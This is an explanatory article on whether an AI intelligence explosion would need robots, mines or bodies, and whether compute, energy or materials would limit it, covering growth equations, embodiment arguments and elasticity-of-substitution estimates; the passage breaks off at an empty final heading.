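# Whether an AI singularity needs robots and raw materials, and whether physical limits would stop it

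## The question and its terms

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up progress so much that earlier trends no longer predict what comes next. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. He called the outcome an intelligence explosion.

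Good's argument depends only on design work. But every AI system runs on computer chips, which come from factories that consume electricity and refined materials. This leads to two disputes. The first is whether a singularity would require AI to have a body, a workforce of robots or new mines, or only better programs. The second is whether finite materials, energy or computing power would end the process before it got far. Both depend heavily on definitions, and writers in the field use the main terms in several senses.

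### What the words mean

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. Most writers propose it as the cause of a singularity. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that advances that would otherwise take years would arrive in months or less. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. They judge that automating AI research has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

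Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, at a competitive cost, the cognitive work people do. Sources differ on how capable it must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets it at the 90th percentile of skilled adults or higher across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Neither definition covers manual work. However, a well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first general AI system includes robotics tests. Under that wording, an AI that outperformed every living scientist but could not handle objects would not yet be general, so AGI would require robots by definition.

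Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues set the standard at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They exclude forecasts about robotics from their scope.

The word "singularity" has a strict sense and a loose one. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the strict sense, taken from mathematics, in which capability becomes infinite at some finite date. The paper distinguishes this from extremely fast growth that would need unlimited time to become infinite. Public discussion mostly uses the loose sense. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the singularity as the moment when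 machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which doesn't require capability to become infinite. Some simple mathematics shows why the loose sense is the relevant one for both disputes.

### Doubling times, and why nothing has to become infinite

A quantity that grows at a constant rate follows the equation A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting amount, t is the time in years and k is the continuous growth rate per year. To find the doubling time, set A(t) equal to 2A₀ and solve for t:

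doubling time = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.69 / k

An economy with a continuous growth rate of 0.69 a year therefore doubles its output in one year. (If output instead rises by 69 per cent over each whole year, it doubles in about 16 months.) The same formula works for computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is the amount of computing adjusted for more efficient algorithms and hardware spending, grows about tenfold a year. That corresponds to a k of 2.3 and a doubling time of roughly three and a half months.

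Growth of this kind is exponential, meaning the doubling time stays the same however large the quantity becomes. In a feedback loop, the growing quantity may also raise its own growth rate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation economists commonly use for such feedback, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the growing quantity. Growth is exponential if r equals 1. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

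The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and AI takes over the research behind each doubling. After one doubling the machine researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the model gives infinite speed after four years.

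Ord objects that each trip round a real loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. He proves that growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero so quickly that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. Any fixed minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth. Suppose, in Solomonoff's example, that no doubling can take less than a month, because somebody has to make and install the chips. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and one month each after that. Speeds never become infinite, but they end up rising about 4,000-fold a year, which no one extrapolating from two-year doublings would have expected.

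Growth like that would also end at some point. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity, and notes that even Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the idea of a singularity, found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Fast growth in nature tends to follow an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. A finite world therefore rules out a singularity in the strict sense, but not in the loose sense. For the loose sense, the important question is whether the curve flattens slightly above present AI or many powers of ten above it.

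### Three feedback loops

"AI improving AI" can mean several processes with very different physical needs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers at an AI company. They find better training methods or generate better data, which makes the next model more capable on the same chips. That model then takes over the research. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Existing factories then make chips that each do more calculations, and these support more capable AI. In the chip production loop, robots increase the number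 of chips. They mine and transport raw materials, and build and operate chip factories. The additional chips run AI systems that design better robots.

| Loop | Main time lag | Physical work it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model; less for adjustments to a finished one | Little: the loop uses chips that already exist |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | Experiments, new equipment and refitted factories |
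| Chip production | Years to build new factories | Mines, transport, construction and robots on a large scale |

The lags are estimates for present conditions, and Forethought expects them to shrink as AI improves the processes behind them. They also vary within a loop. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay, but an advance at ASML requires new machines to be built and installed. Chan and colleagues describe a sharper contrast between improved software, which a developer can use for further research almost immediately, and better hardware, which usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

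Only the chip production loop needs robots and mines on a large scale. Improving chip technology also takes physical work, such as testing in laboratories and refitting factories, but humans can keep doing that work while AI automates the thinking. The software loop depends on existing chips and power stations. In principle it does not need more of them, but whether it can go far without more is one of the main points in dispute.

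A loop can also be too weak to cause an explosion. Forethought's test is whether output more than doubles when the inputs double. If it does, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If it less than doubles, progress speeds up when AI takes over the work and then slows down again. Forethought treats the loops as cumulative, so chip technology, and later chip production, could continue an explosion that software alone could not sustain.

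### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about robots and resources tend to mix the following claims:

- AI needs a body in order to learn.
- AI needs robots as labour.
- AI needs materials from the ground as inputs.
- Finite materials or energy put a ceiling on how far AI can go.

These claims are about different things, so evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Whether learning requires a body depends on how much a system can find out from text, images, simulations and the reports of others, without senses and limbs of its own. A system without a body that matched people at all cognitive work would refute the claim that learning requires one, regardless of the supply of raw materials.

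An AI would need robots for physical labour only if human workers were too few, too slow or unwilling. People already dig ore and build chip factories, and they could do so for an AI that had no robots.

AI obviously needs some raw materials, because chips are made from them. The more interesting claim is that it needs far more material than existing chips and power plants already contain. Hardly anyone denies that physical limits exist, so the argument is about how high they are. A limit a thousand times above present production would leave room for a great deal of change.

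### Precondition, accelerator, constraint

Each of these physical things can affect a singularity in more than one way. A precondition is something a singularity cannot happen without. An accelerator makes it happen sooner or faster, although it would have happened anyway. A constraint limits how fast or how far it goes. Electricity can be any of the three. Computers need some electricity to run, an extra power station lets a developer train the next model earlier, and a fixed supply limits how much computing anyone can do. Jafari and colleagues study constraints, converting a data centre's power, cooling, memory and bandwidth into mathematical limits on improvement.

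Some constraints affect only the speed of a software-driven explosion. Chan and colleagues list several frictions that might slow it: diminishing returns to research, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. Any of these could become a bottleneck, an input or task that limits total output however much the other inputs grow. Of these, computing power is most directly connected to factories and mines.

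The role of robots depends on how far AI can progress without them. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, the software and chip technology feedback loops are both too weak to accelerate progress, so AI takes off only once machines can also expand chip production. Robots are then a precondition. In another scenario, software alone brings enormous gains within months, and the resulting AI then transforms factories. Robots arrive after the intelligence explosion has begun, as one of its products, and accelerate it further. The intelligence explosion also leads to growth in physical production, which some authors call an industrial explosion.

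This also connects the two disputes, because if growth in extraction is a precondition for the singularity, every limit on extraction is a limit on the singularity too. Poorer ores, a shortage of refineries or the years it takes to open a mine would hold AI back as surely as a lack of new ideas. The claim that AI must first build an industry of robots and mines therefore strengthens the argument from scarcity. If extraction is only an accelerator, the same shortages would delay the singularity. And if software running on existing chips can improve enough, the shortages may not matter until AI has already passed human ability.

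Even if AI needed no new mines, physical limits could still stall an intelligence explosion. A fixed stock of chips can perform only so many experiments a year, and a fixed power supply can run only so many chips.

### Four positions

Writers on these questions take four main positions, and some combine them:

- AI can pass human intelligence only if it acts in the world through a body, because understanding depends on that contact.
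- A singularity requires a physical industry of robots, mines, power plants and chip factories that AI can expand, and this industry has to grow first.
- AI can improve its own software on hardware that already exists, far enough to pass human ability before any such industry appears.
- Finite materials, energy or computing power will end the process early, whichever route it takes.

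## The case that intelligence needs a body

People who hold that AI needs a body in order to think disagree about what the body is for. Their claims come in three versions:

- Constitutive: having a body is part of what thinking is, so a system without one does not think, however good its answers look.
- Developmental: a mind can form only by acting in the world and dealing with the results, as a child does.
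- Data: a body gathers information that text and video leave out.

Extra training data could make up for an AI's missing body if the data version is right, no matter whose body collected the data, but it never could if the constitutive version is right.

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer, rather than only to the people who read its output. He was writing about symbolic AI, in which a program combines tokens by explicit rules that refer only to the tokens' shapes.

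Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as codebreakers do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language, because every definition would lead only to more unknown signs. A purely symbolic program has no first language either. It lacks grounding, a connection between its symbols and the things they are about.

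Harnad's proposed solution has three layers. The senses first produce what he called iconic representations, internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the eye or ear, which let an animal or machine tell two horses apart. The animal or machine then learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, so it can identify a horse. The names of such categories are the elementary symbols, which language can combine. If "horse" and "stripes" are already grounded, the description "horse with stripes" gives "zebra" a meaning, and a person who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from it. Harnad suggested using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to learn the categories.

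This is the constitutive version applied to meaning. Harnad rejected the idea that thinking is a self-contained module that engineers could later connect to a camera. But he required less than a human body. A system must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols stand for, and only its elementary symbols need direct contact with the world. Other words can inherit their meaning from these, so how much direct contact a system needs depends largely on how many elementary symbols there have to be.

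Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, apply the problem to large language models, which learn by predicting text. They write that, from the standpoint of cognitive science, one can argue that these models capture only the statistics of language, without deeper understanding. They describe multimodal models, which link language to images or to a robot's actions, as attempts to avoid the problem. A model that has learned from millions of captioned photographs of horses has something close to Harnad's first two layers. His argument is therefore strongest against systems that learn from text alone.

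### Building from the bottom up

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar view through engineering. He complained that AI researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems, hoping the pieces would one day fit together, although nobody understood human intelligence well enough to divide it correctly. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991), he proposed building complete but simple robots, which he called Creatures, and making them more capable step by step.

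A conventional robot of the time built an internal model of its surroundings, then planned, then moved. Brooks's robots had no central planner. They ran several simple behaviours in parallel, each connecting sensing directly to action, so that one might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. The robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices. A companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), named embodiment and situatedness as cornerstones of the approach. Situatedness means that a robot responds to the world in front of it rather than to an abstract description. Brooks's position is also constitutive, since his design has no thinking part that could be detached from the sensors and motors.

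Brooks also argued from evolution. Life spent about 3.5 billion years developing movement, perception and the ability to survive in a changing environment, while expert knowledge goes back a few thousand years at most. He inferred that moving and perceiving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly easy to add to them.

The timescales show the order in which abilities evolved, but engineers do not have to follow it. Language models became fluent without first learning to move. A defender of Brooks can reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so benefited from those 3.5 billion years of evolution. That may well be true, but if a system can get those benefits from text, it does not need a body of its own.

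In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for those who want to study complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are also real environments, where a program can act and observe the results, and experiments in them take much less money and effort.

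### Learning by acting

The developmental version draws on the study of infants. In 2005 the cognitive scientists Linda Smith and Michael Gasser set out the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that intelligence emerges as an agent interacts with its environment through sensing and movement. Babies look, grasp, explore and communicate with other people, and what they do partly determines the order of their experiences. Most AI models instead learn from shuffled examples that somebody else has selected.

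Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, build on this hypothesis. They argue that a language model learns from a fixed collection of data and does not care whether its statements are true, so it cannot adjust its knowledge or look for information that would correct it. They say this lack of care is why models produce plausible falsehoods and why developers struggle to align them with human wishes. In their view, an agent that had to keep itself going in the world would learn the value of truth. It would also learn about cause and effect by changing something and observing what followed, and it would discover affordances, the uses that a thing offers to a particular agent, as a chair offers a person somewhere to sit.

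Paolo and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Two kittens shared a carousel. One controlled its movement, while the other rode along and received the same visual input. Only the active kitten's vision developed normally. This shows that kittens need to control their movement to develop normal vision, but not that an artificial system needs to move to learn mathematics or programming. Paolo and colleagues add that every known form of intelligence has a body, but until recently every known form also consisted of living cells.

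They also use the word "embodied" broadly. A network router qualifies if it senses traffic, learns from it and redirects it, and they expect personal assistants based on language models to become embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". By that standard, an AI that writes code, runs it and learns from the errors would have much of the embodiment they call for, without a robot. Chinese work is similarly broad. *China's Embodied AI*, a Center for Security and Emerging Technology report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, describes a nationwide move towards both physical and virtual embodiment as a route to AGI.

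### What language leaves out

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, combine the developmental and data versions of the argument. They concede that machines without bodies already match people at many intellectual tasks, but argue that general intelligence cannot emerge without a body.

One of their reasons is that a plan depends on the body that will carry it out. A route through a building is feasible only if the ceilings are high enough and the floors strong enough for whoever takes it, so even abstract planning has to take account of physical constraints. Another is that a sentence records somebody's interpretation of a scene and leaves out most of the detail. The statement that pork belly is edible leaves out that somebody must have cleaned and cooked it, and that the eater must have no allergy or religious objection. They argue that any explanation of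 why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately relies on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm.

The banana example supports the conclusion that somebody must have eaten a banana, but not that the system giving the advice must have. Most people know that certain mushrooms are poisonous without having tried them. Like the person who recognises a zebra from a description, they rely on experience that others have put into words.

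Tan and Jaiswal also argue that, because there is no accepted test for AGI, whether a system qualifies depends on what informed people believe. They expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI has operated a robot for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. They may be right about researchers' opinions, but a system can have an ability before anyone is convinced of it.

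In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, puts more weight on missing data. He suspects that language models learn which words go together without learning about the things the words describe. Anyone who has seen a fridge knows that "The fridge is in the apple" describes something impossible. A system that had never seen either object could still reject the sentence if it had learned, from enough text, a special grammatical rule for the words "apple" and "fridge". Training rewards whatever predicts the next word, so a model will probably learn such rules wherever they are easier to learn than how the world works.

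Spiegel warns against drawing conclusions about the physical world from board games. A list of the moves in a game of Othello determines the position, so a program can work out the board from the list, but he sees no reason to think that a description in words determines the state of the world in the same way. He also doubts that adding images and recorded actions would be enough. Developers usually train separate components for each type of data and then join them, which he thinks breaks connections such as the one between seeing a thing and handling it. There is also no store of data on bodily action comparable to the text and images people have put online. He would prefer a system to learn through interaction from the start.

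The computer scientist Yann LeCun agrees that text is not enough. He holds that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he wants to build AI around a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will develop and what an action would change. A system can learn much of this by watching video. Tan and Jaiswal point out that LeCun's 2022 and 2023 papers on world models say little or nothing about human-level AI needing a body. He wants richer data and a different design, and his argument against language models does not depend on the learner having a body, although those papers do not explicitly deny that one is necessary.

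### Signals from inside the body

The arguments so far concern contact with the outside world. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) calls this external embodiment and argues that AI also needs internal embodiment, which it defines as "the persistent modeling of an agent's own internal state". In animals this includes sensing hunger or temperature and acting to keep them within the range that life requires. The researchers are at the University of Southern California, the University of California, Los Angeles and Google DeepMind, and the journal *Neuron* published their paper in April 2026.

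Kadambi and colleagues argue that internal bodily signals influence what people remember, what they pay attention to and how they understand others. When a dinner guest asks where the salt is, the listener locates it in relation to their own hand, prepares to reach for it and realises that the guest wants it passed. Kadambi and colleagues also think that internal signals are a different sort of data from sights and sounds, because an organism dies if it lets its internal signals drift too far. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025) argues that organisms learn what matters to them by sensing their own bodily states, so their picture of the world includes what is good or bad for them.

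A multimodal language model turns text and images into numbers, processes them and produces an output. It has no lasting internal condition to protect. Kadambi and colleagues conclude that developers must add one for models to generalise as people do and treat people well. As early support, they cite experiments in which artificial agents helped one another only when the designers had linked the agents' internal states.

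Kadambi and colleagues propose a modest remedy. A developer would give the model variables for energy, heat stress and arousal that change over time and affect its rewards. One suggested test places the model in a simulated environment where it must sometimes rest or look for food, even if this conflicts with its assigned task. The variables do not have to copy biology. They could track uncertainty, processing load and confidence, according to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* (2026). So although the researchers treat the body as part of human thought itself, they would accept software that does the same job in a machine.

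The paper claims that a model can interpret the word "hunger" without ever having experienced a need. It also claims that lacking a body causes errors, such as failing to recognise a human figure in a pattern of dots. Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and designs to correct many of these errors. If that happens, a system could do such tasks without experiencing needs. An intelligence explosion depends on what AI can do, so one could still happen even if the paper is entirely right about experience.

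### Testing the inference

*Toward Embodied AGI* (2025), a review of the field, describes embodied AI as either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition, which are very different claims. Spiegel makes the second claim, saying that any complete definition of AGI must include solving physical problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. Under that definition, AGI needs robots, as it does under the wording of the Metaculus question. But the definition doesn't settle whether a system that can't do such tasks could design better AI than any human team, which is all that Good's argument requires.

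Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics rather than AGI. They reply that one could exclude vision and language on the same grounds, until only abstract reasoning remained. Decades of early AI research concentrated on abstract reasoning and oversimplified the problem. This is a fair warning that abilities may depend on one another. But to show that scientific or engineering research depends on motor control, they would need evidence about research, which the history of early AI does not provide.

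An argument that does not rest on a definition has to establish several things:

- There is some cognitive ability, described without reference to handling objects, that advanced intellectual work requires.
- A system cannot acquire this ability from text, images, video, simulations, software environments and the reports of people who have bodies.
- The shortfall is a ceiling. If a body only makes learning quicker, developers may be able to compensate with more data or computing, and the body is an accelerator rather than a precondition.
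- The body has to be physical. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment allows a virtual environment, and Paolo and colleagues would accept a router.

The main difficulty for the constitutive version is getting from a claim about what thought is to a claim about what it can achieve. Harnad admits that even a system that passed his tests might lack subjective meaning. If a system can act correctly without subjective meaning, it might also design a better chip without it. Supporters of the developmental version have to show that the route infants take to intelligence is the only one, rather than just the one open to animals.

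The data version is the easiest to test, because its supporters can specify which information is missing and developers can try to supply it. It also implies a limited need for robots. If people wearing cameras and sensors, or a few thousand robots, recorded the missing experience once, every later model could train on copies of it. Robots might then be needed to surpass human intelligence, as laboratory instruments are needed for chemistry, without a large robot industry having to come first.

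## The case that software can get there first

People who expect software to get there first think AI will take over research before it takes over physical labour. They also think the resulting improvements will build on one another long enough for AI to surpass human ability on roughly the chips that already exist.

### Why research would come before factories

Forethought expects AI to automate AI companies' software research first, chip design second and chip production last, partly because of differences in access to data. AI companies do their software research on their own computers, so they can generate all the training examples they need. Chipmaking relies on specialists at other firms who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, and AI developers have trouble collecting that knowledge.

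Software research also involves fewer kinds of task than chip research, and far fewer than chip production. A computer can score a change to a training program automatically, but testing new chip technology requires physical experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect abundant AI labour to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive.

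Software also has an advantage because it is easy to copy. A trained model is a file, so once one copy can do a research job, the company can run as many copies as its chips allow. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) express the size of this workforce as A × K / c, where K is the computing available for running models, c is the computing that one AI researcher needs, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms therefore enlarge the workforce even without more chips. The software that controls a robot is just as easy to copy, but somebody still has to build each robot.

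These arguments are about the order in which AI takes over different jobs. A company could automate its researchers long before anyone automates a mine and still soon stop making progress.

### When improvement feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion may not follow once machines can design better machines, because ideas become harder to find and each further gain takes more research than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), whereas Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The economist Karthik Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that AI developers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

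Ord sets out the usual way to model this, which adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips C, then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this gives:

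dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the feedback equation dA/dt = kA^r again, with r = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. It must exceed 1 for an explosion to happen.

Small differences in the return have large effects. Suppose AI does all the research without duplication, chips stay fixed, and the first doubling of cumulative research takes a year. With a return of 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so the eleventh takes three months. With 0.8, each takes 15 per cent longer, so the eleventh takes four years.

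Researchers estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli puts the continuous growth rate of efficiency at 0.92 a year and that of research staff at 0.86, so the return is 1.07. Each doubling of research then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain that would pay for the next doubling. He compares this with earlier estimates:

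| Area of software | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly for running trained models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Three of the four ranges include both acceleration and fading. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from evidence of this kind that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of accelerating by itself, leaving aside regulation and conflict. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that a software explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about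 a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten.

However, the language-model figures come from a period when AI companies were both hiring staff and buying chips. If the extra chips produced much of the improvement, the return to research labour alone is lower than estimated.

### How an explosion would speed up and level off

Even a return above 1 would not last forever. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate until the generation time could get no shorter, then continue as a much faster exponential, and finally level off as AI approached a ceiling.

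A logistic equation describes the last part of this path:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/M

M is the ceiling on A. While A is far below M, the second term has little effect and growth looks exponential. The growth rate has halved when A reaches half of M, and growth stops when A reaches M.

Ord also gives an equation, dA/dt = A log A, for growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date. The equation might apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew.

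Software progress could stop at the limits of what silicon chips or neural networks can do. Training data may also lack the information that some skills require, or the AI that starts the process may have flaws that its successors cannot overcome. Forethought estimates that software could become about 10¹² times as efficient before it reaches physical limits. The estimate starts with an AI that matches top human experts and took 10²⁹ calculations to train. That is about 10⁵ times as many as a person's learning takes, and closing this gap accounts for part of the estimated gain. The remaining factor of 10⁷ is a guess, with very wide uncertainty, about how far software could improve on the human brain.

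Forethought also thinks effective compute could conceivably double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years, because developers can test some improvements to finished models within a day. Ord doubts that such quick improvements could sustain the whole process. An AI agent might repeatedly redesign its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. But he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves, and training a better model takes months.

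Progress could still be dangerously fast without this acceleration. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year. He also warns that nobody can tell from returns measured over a limited period whether an explosion will follow, because that depends on returns at levels of ability no system has reached.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to the software route is that AI research depends on experiments. Researchers often can't tell from theory whether a new training method will help, so they train models with and without it, which takes chips. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips as before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

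Careful thought can replace some experiments, because researchers may be able to choose more promising ideas, test them on smaller models or stop a failing run early. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing to labour when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing. Computing and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits what more of the other can achieve.

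A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs. With equal weights on research labour L and computing K, research output Y is:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes Y = √(LK). Suppose L and K both start at 1, which makes Y equal to 1 as well, and then AI increases research labour 100-fold while the stock of chips stays fixed:

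- If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and Y = 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 2.
- If σ is 1, then Y = √100 = 10.
- If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and Y = (5 + 0.5)², or about 30.

For any σ below 1, output also has a ceiling that no amount of research labour can raise:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |
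| 2 | 30 | No ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. If computing had a weight of ¼ rather than ½, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 4. Nobody has good evidence for equal weights in AI research, so the table shows how sensitive the result is to the elasticity and is not a forecast.

Whitfill and Wu add diminishing returns to this model. If σ is below 1, AI labour can raise research effort only up to the ceiling, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows. Progress would avoid slowing only if each improvement in algorithms made further proportional improvements easier to find. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the stock of chips sets no ceiling, and the outcome depends on the return to research.

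### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they could see how much companies responded by using more computing per employee.

Their baseline version measures research computing by the number of calculations and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. An alternative version measures computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

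The results conflict because one version uses the price of a single calculation and the other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest models. Calculations became much cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at their scale became more expensive, and the price of those experiments rose faster than wages. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their money on computing. This looks like switching to a cheaper substitute if calculations are what matter. If large experiments are what matter, companies were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

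Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it did. Both versions also assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That ratio comes from one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs used 10 per cent. The estimates of σ could still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but not if it changed much over the decade. A constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments never changed, so Whitfill and Wu effectively assumed a fixed value for an input that the alternative version depends on.

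### Davidson's reply

Critics of the software route have also used estimates from other industries. The research organisation Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the two inputs are weighted equally, that would limit AI progress to five or six times its present speed, however many AI researchers were added.

Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour by many powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers answered a survey, and their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher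 at a company were as good as its best.

Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as an explosion proceeds. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms do not increase how many of these can be run. Davidson responds that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

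This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against one of, say, 0.7, because the number of researchers was rising over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold annual growth in the staff of leading AI companies, which could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

Davidson then judges elasticities by the limit they imply on how much research can speed up. Elasticities from the wider economy imply that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of only 2 to 100. He finds a limit below 10 implausible, given how much such researchers could do to design better experiments and optimise every part of the process. This relies on his judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low limit.

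Davidson concludes that the elasticity σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, in which case a shortage of chips would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. But his own formula suggests a larger effect, because a 1,000-fold rise in research labour raises output about 32-fold when σ is 1 and only about 10-fold when it is 0.83. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, equal to about five years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year. He thinks a large software explosion is a serious possibility, but less likely than not.

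### How far algorithmic gains depend on scale

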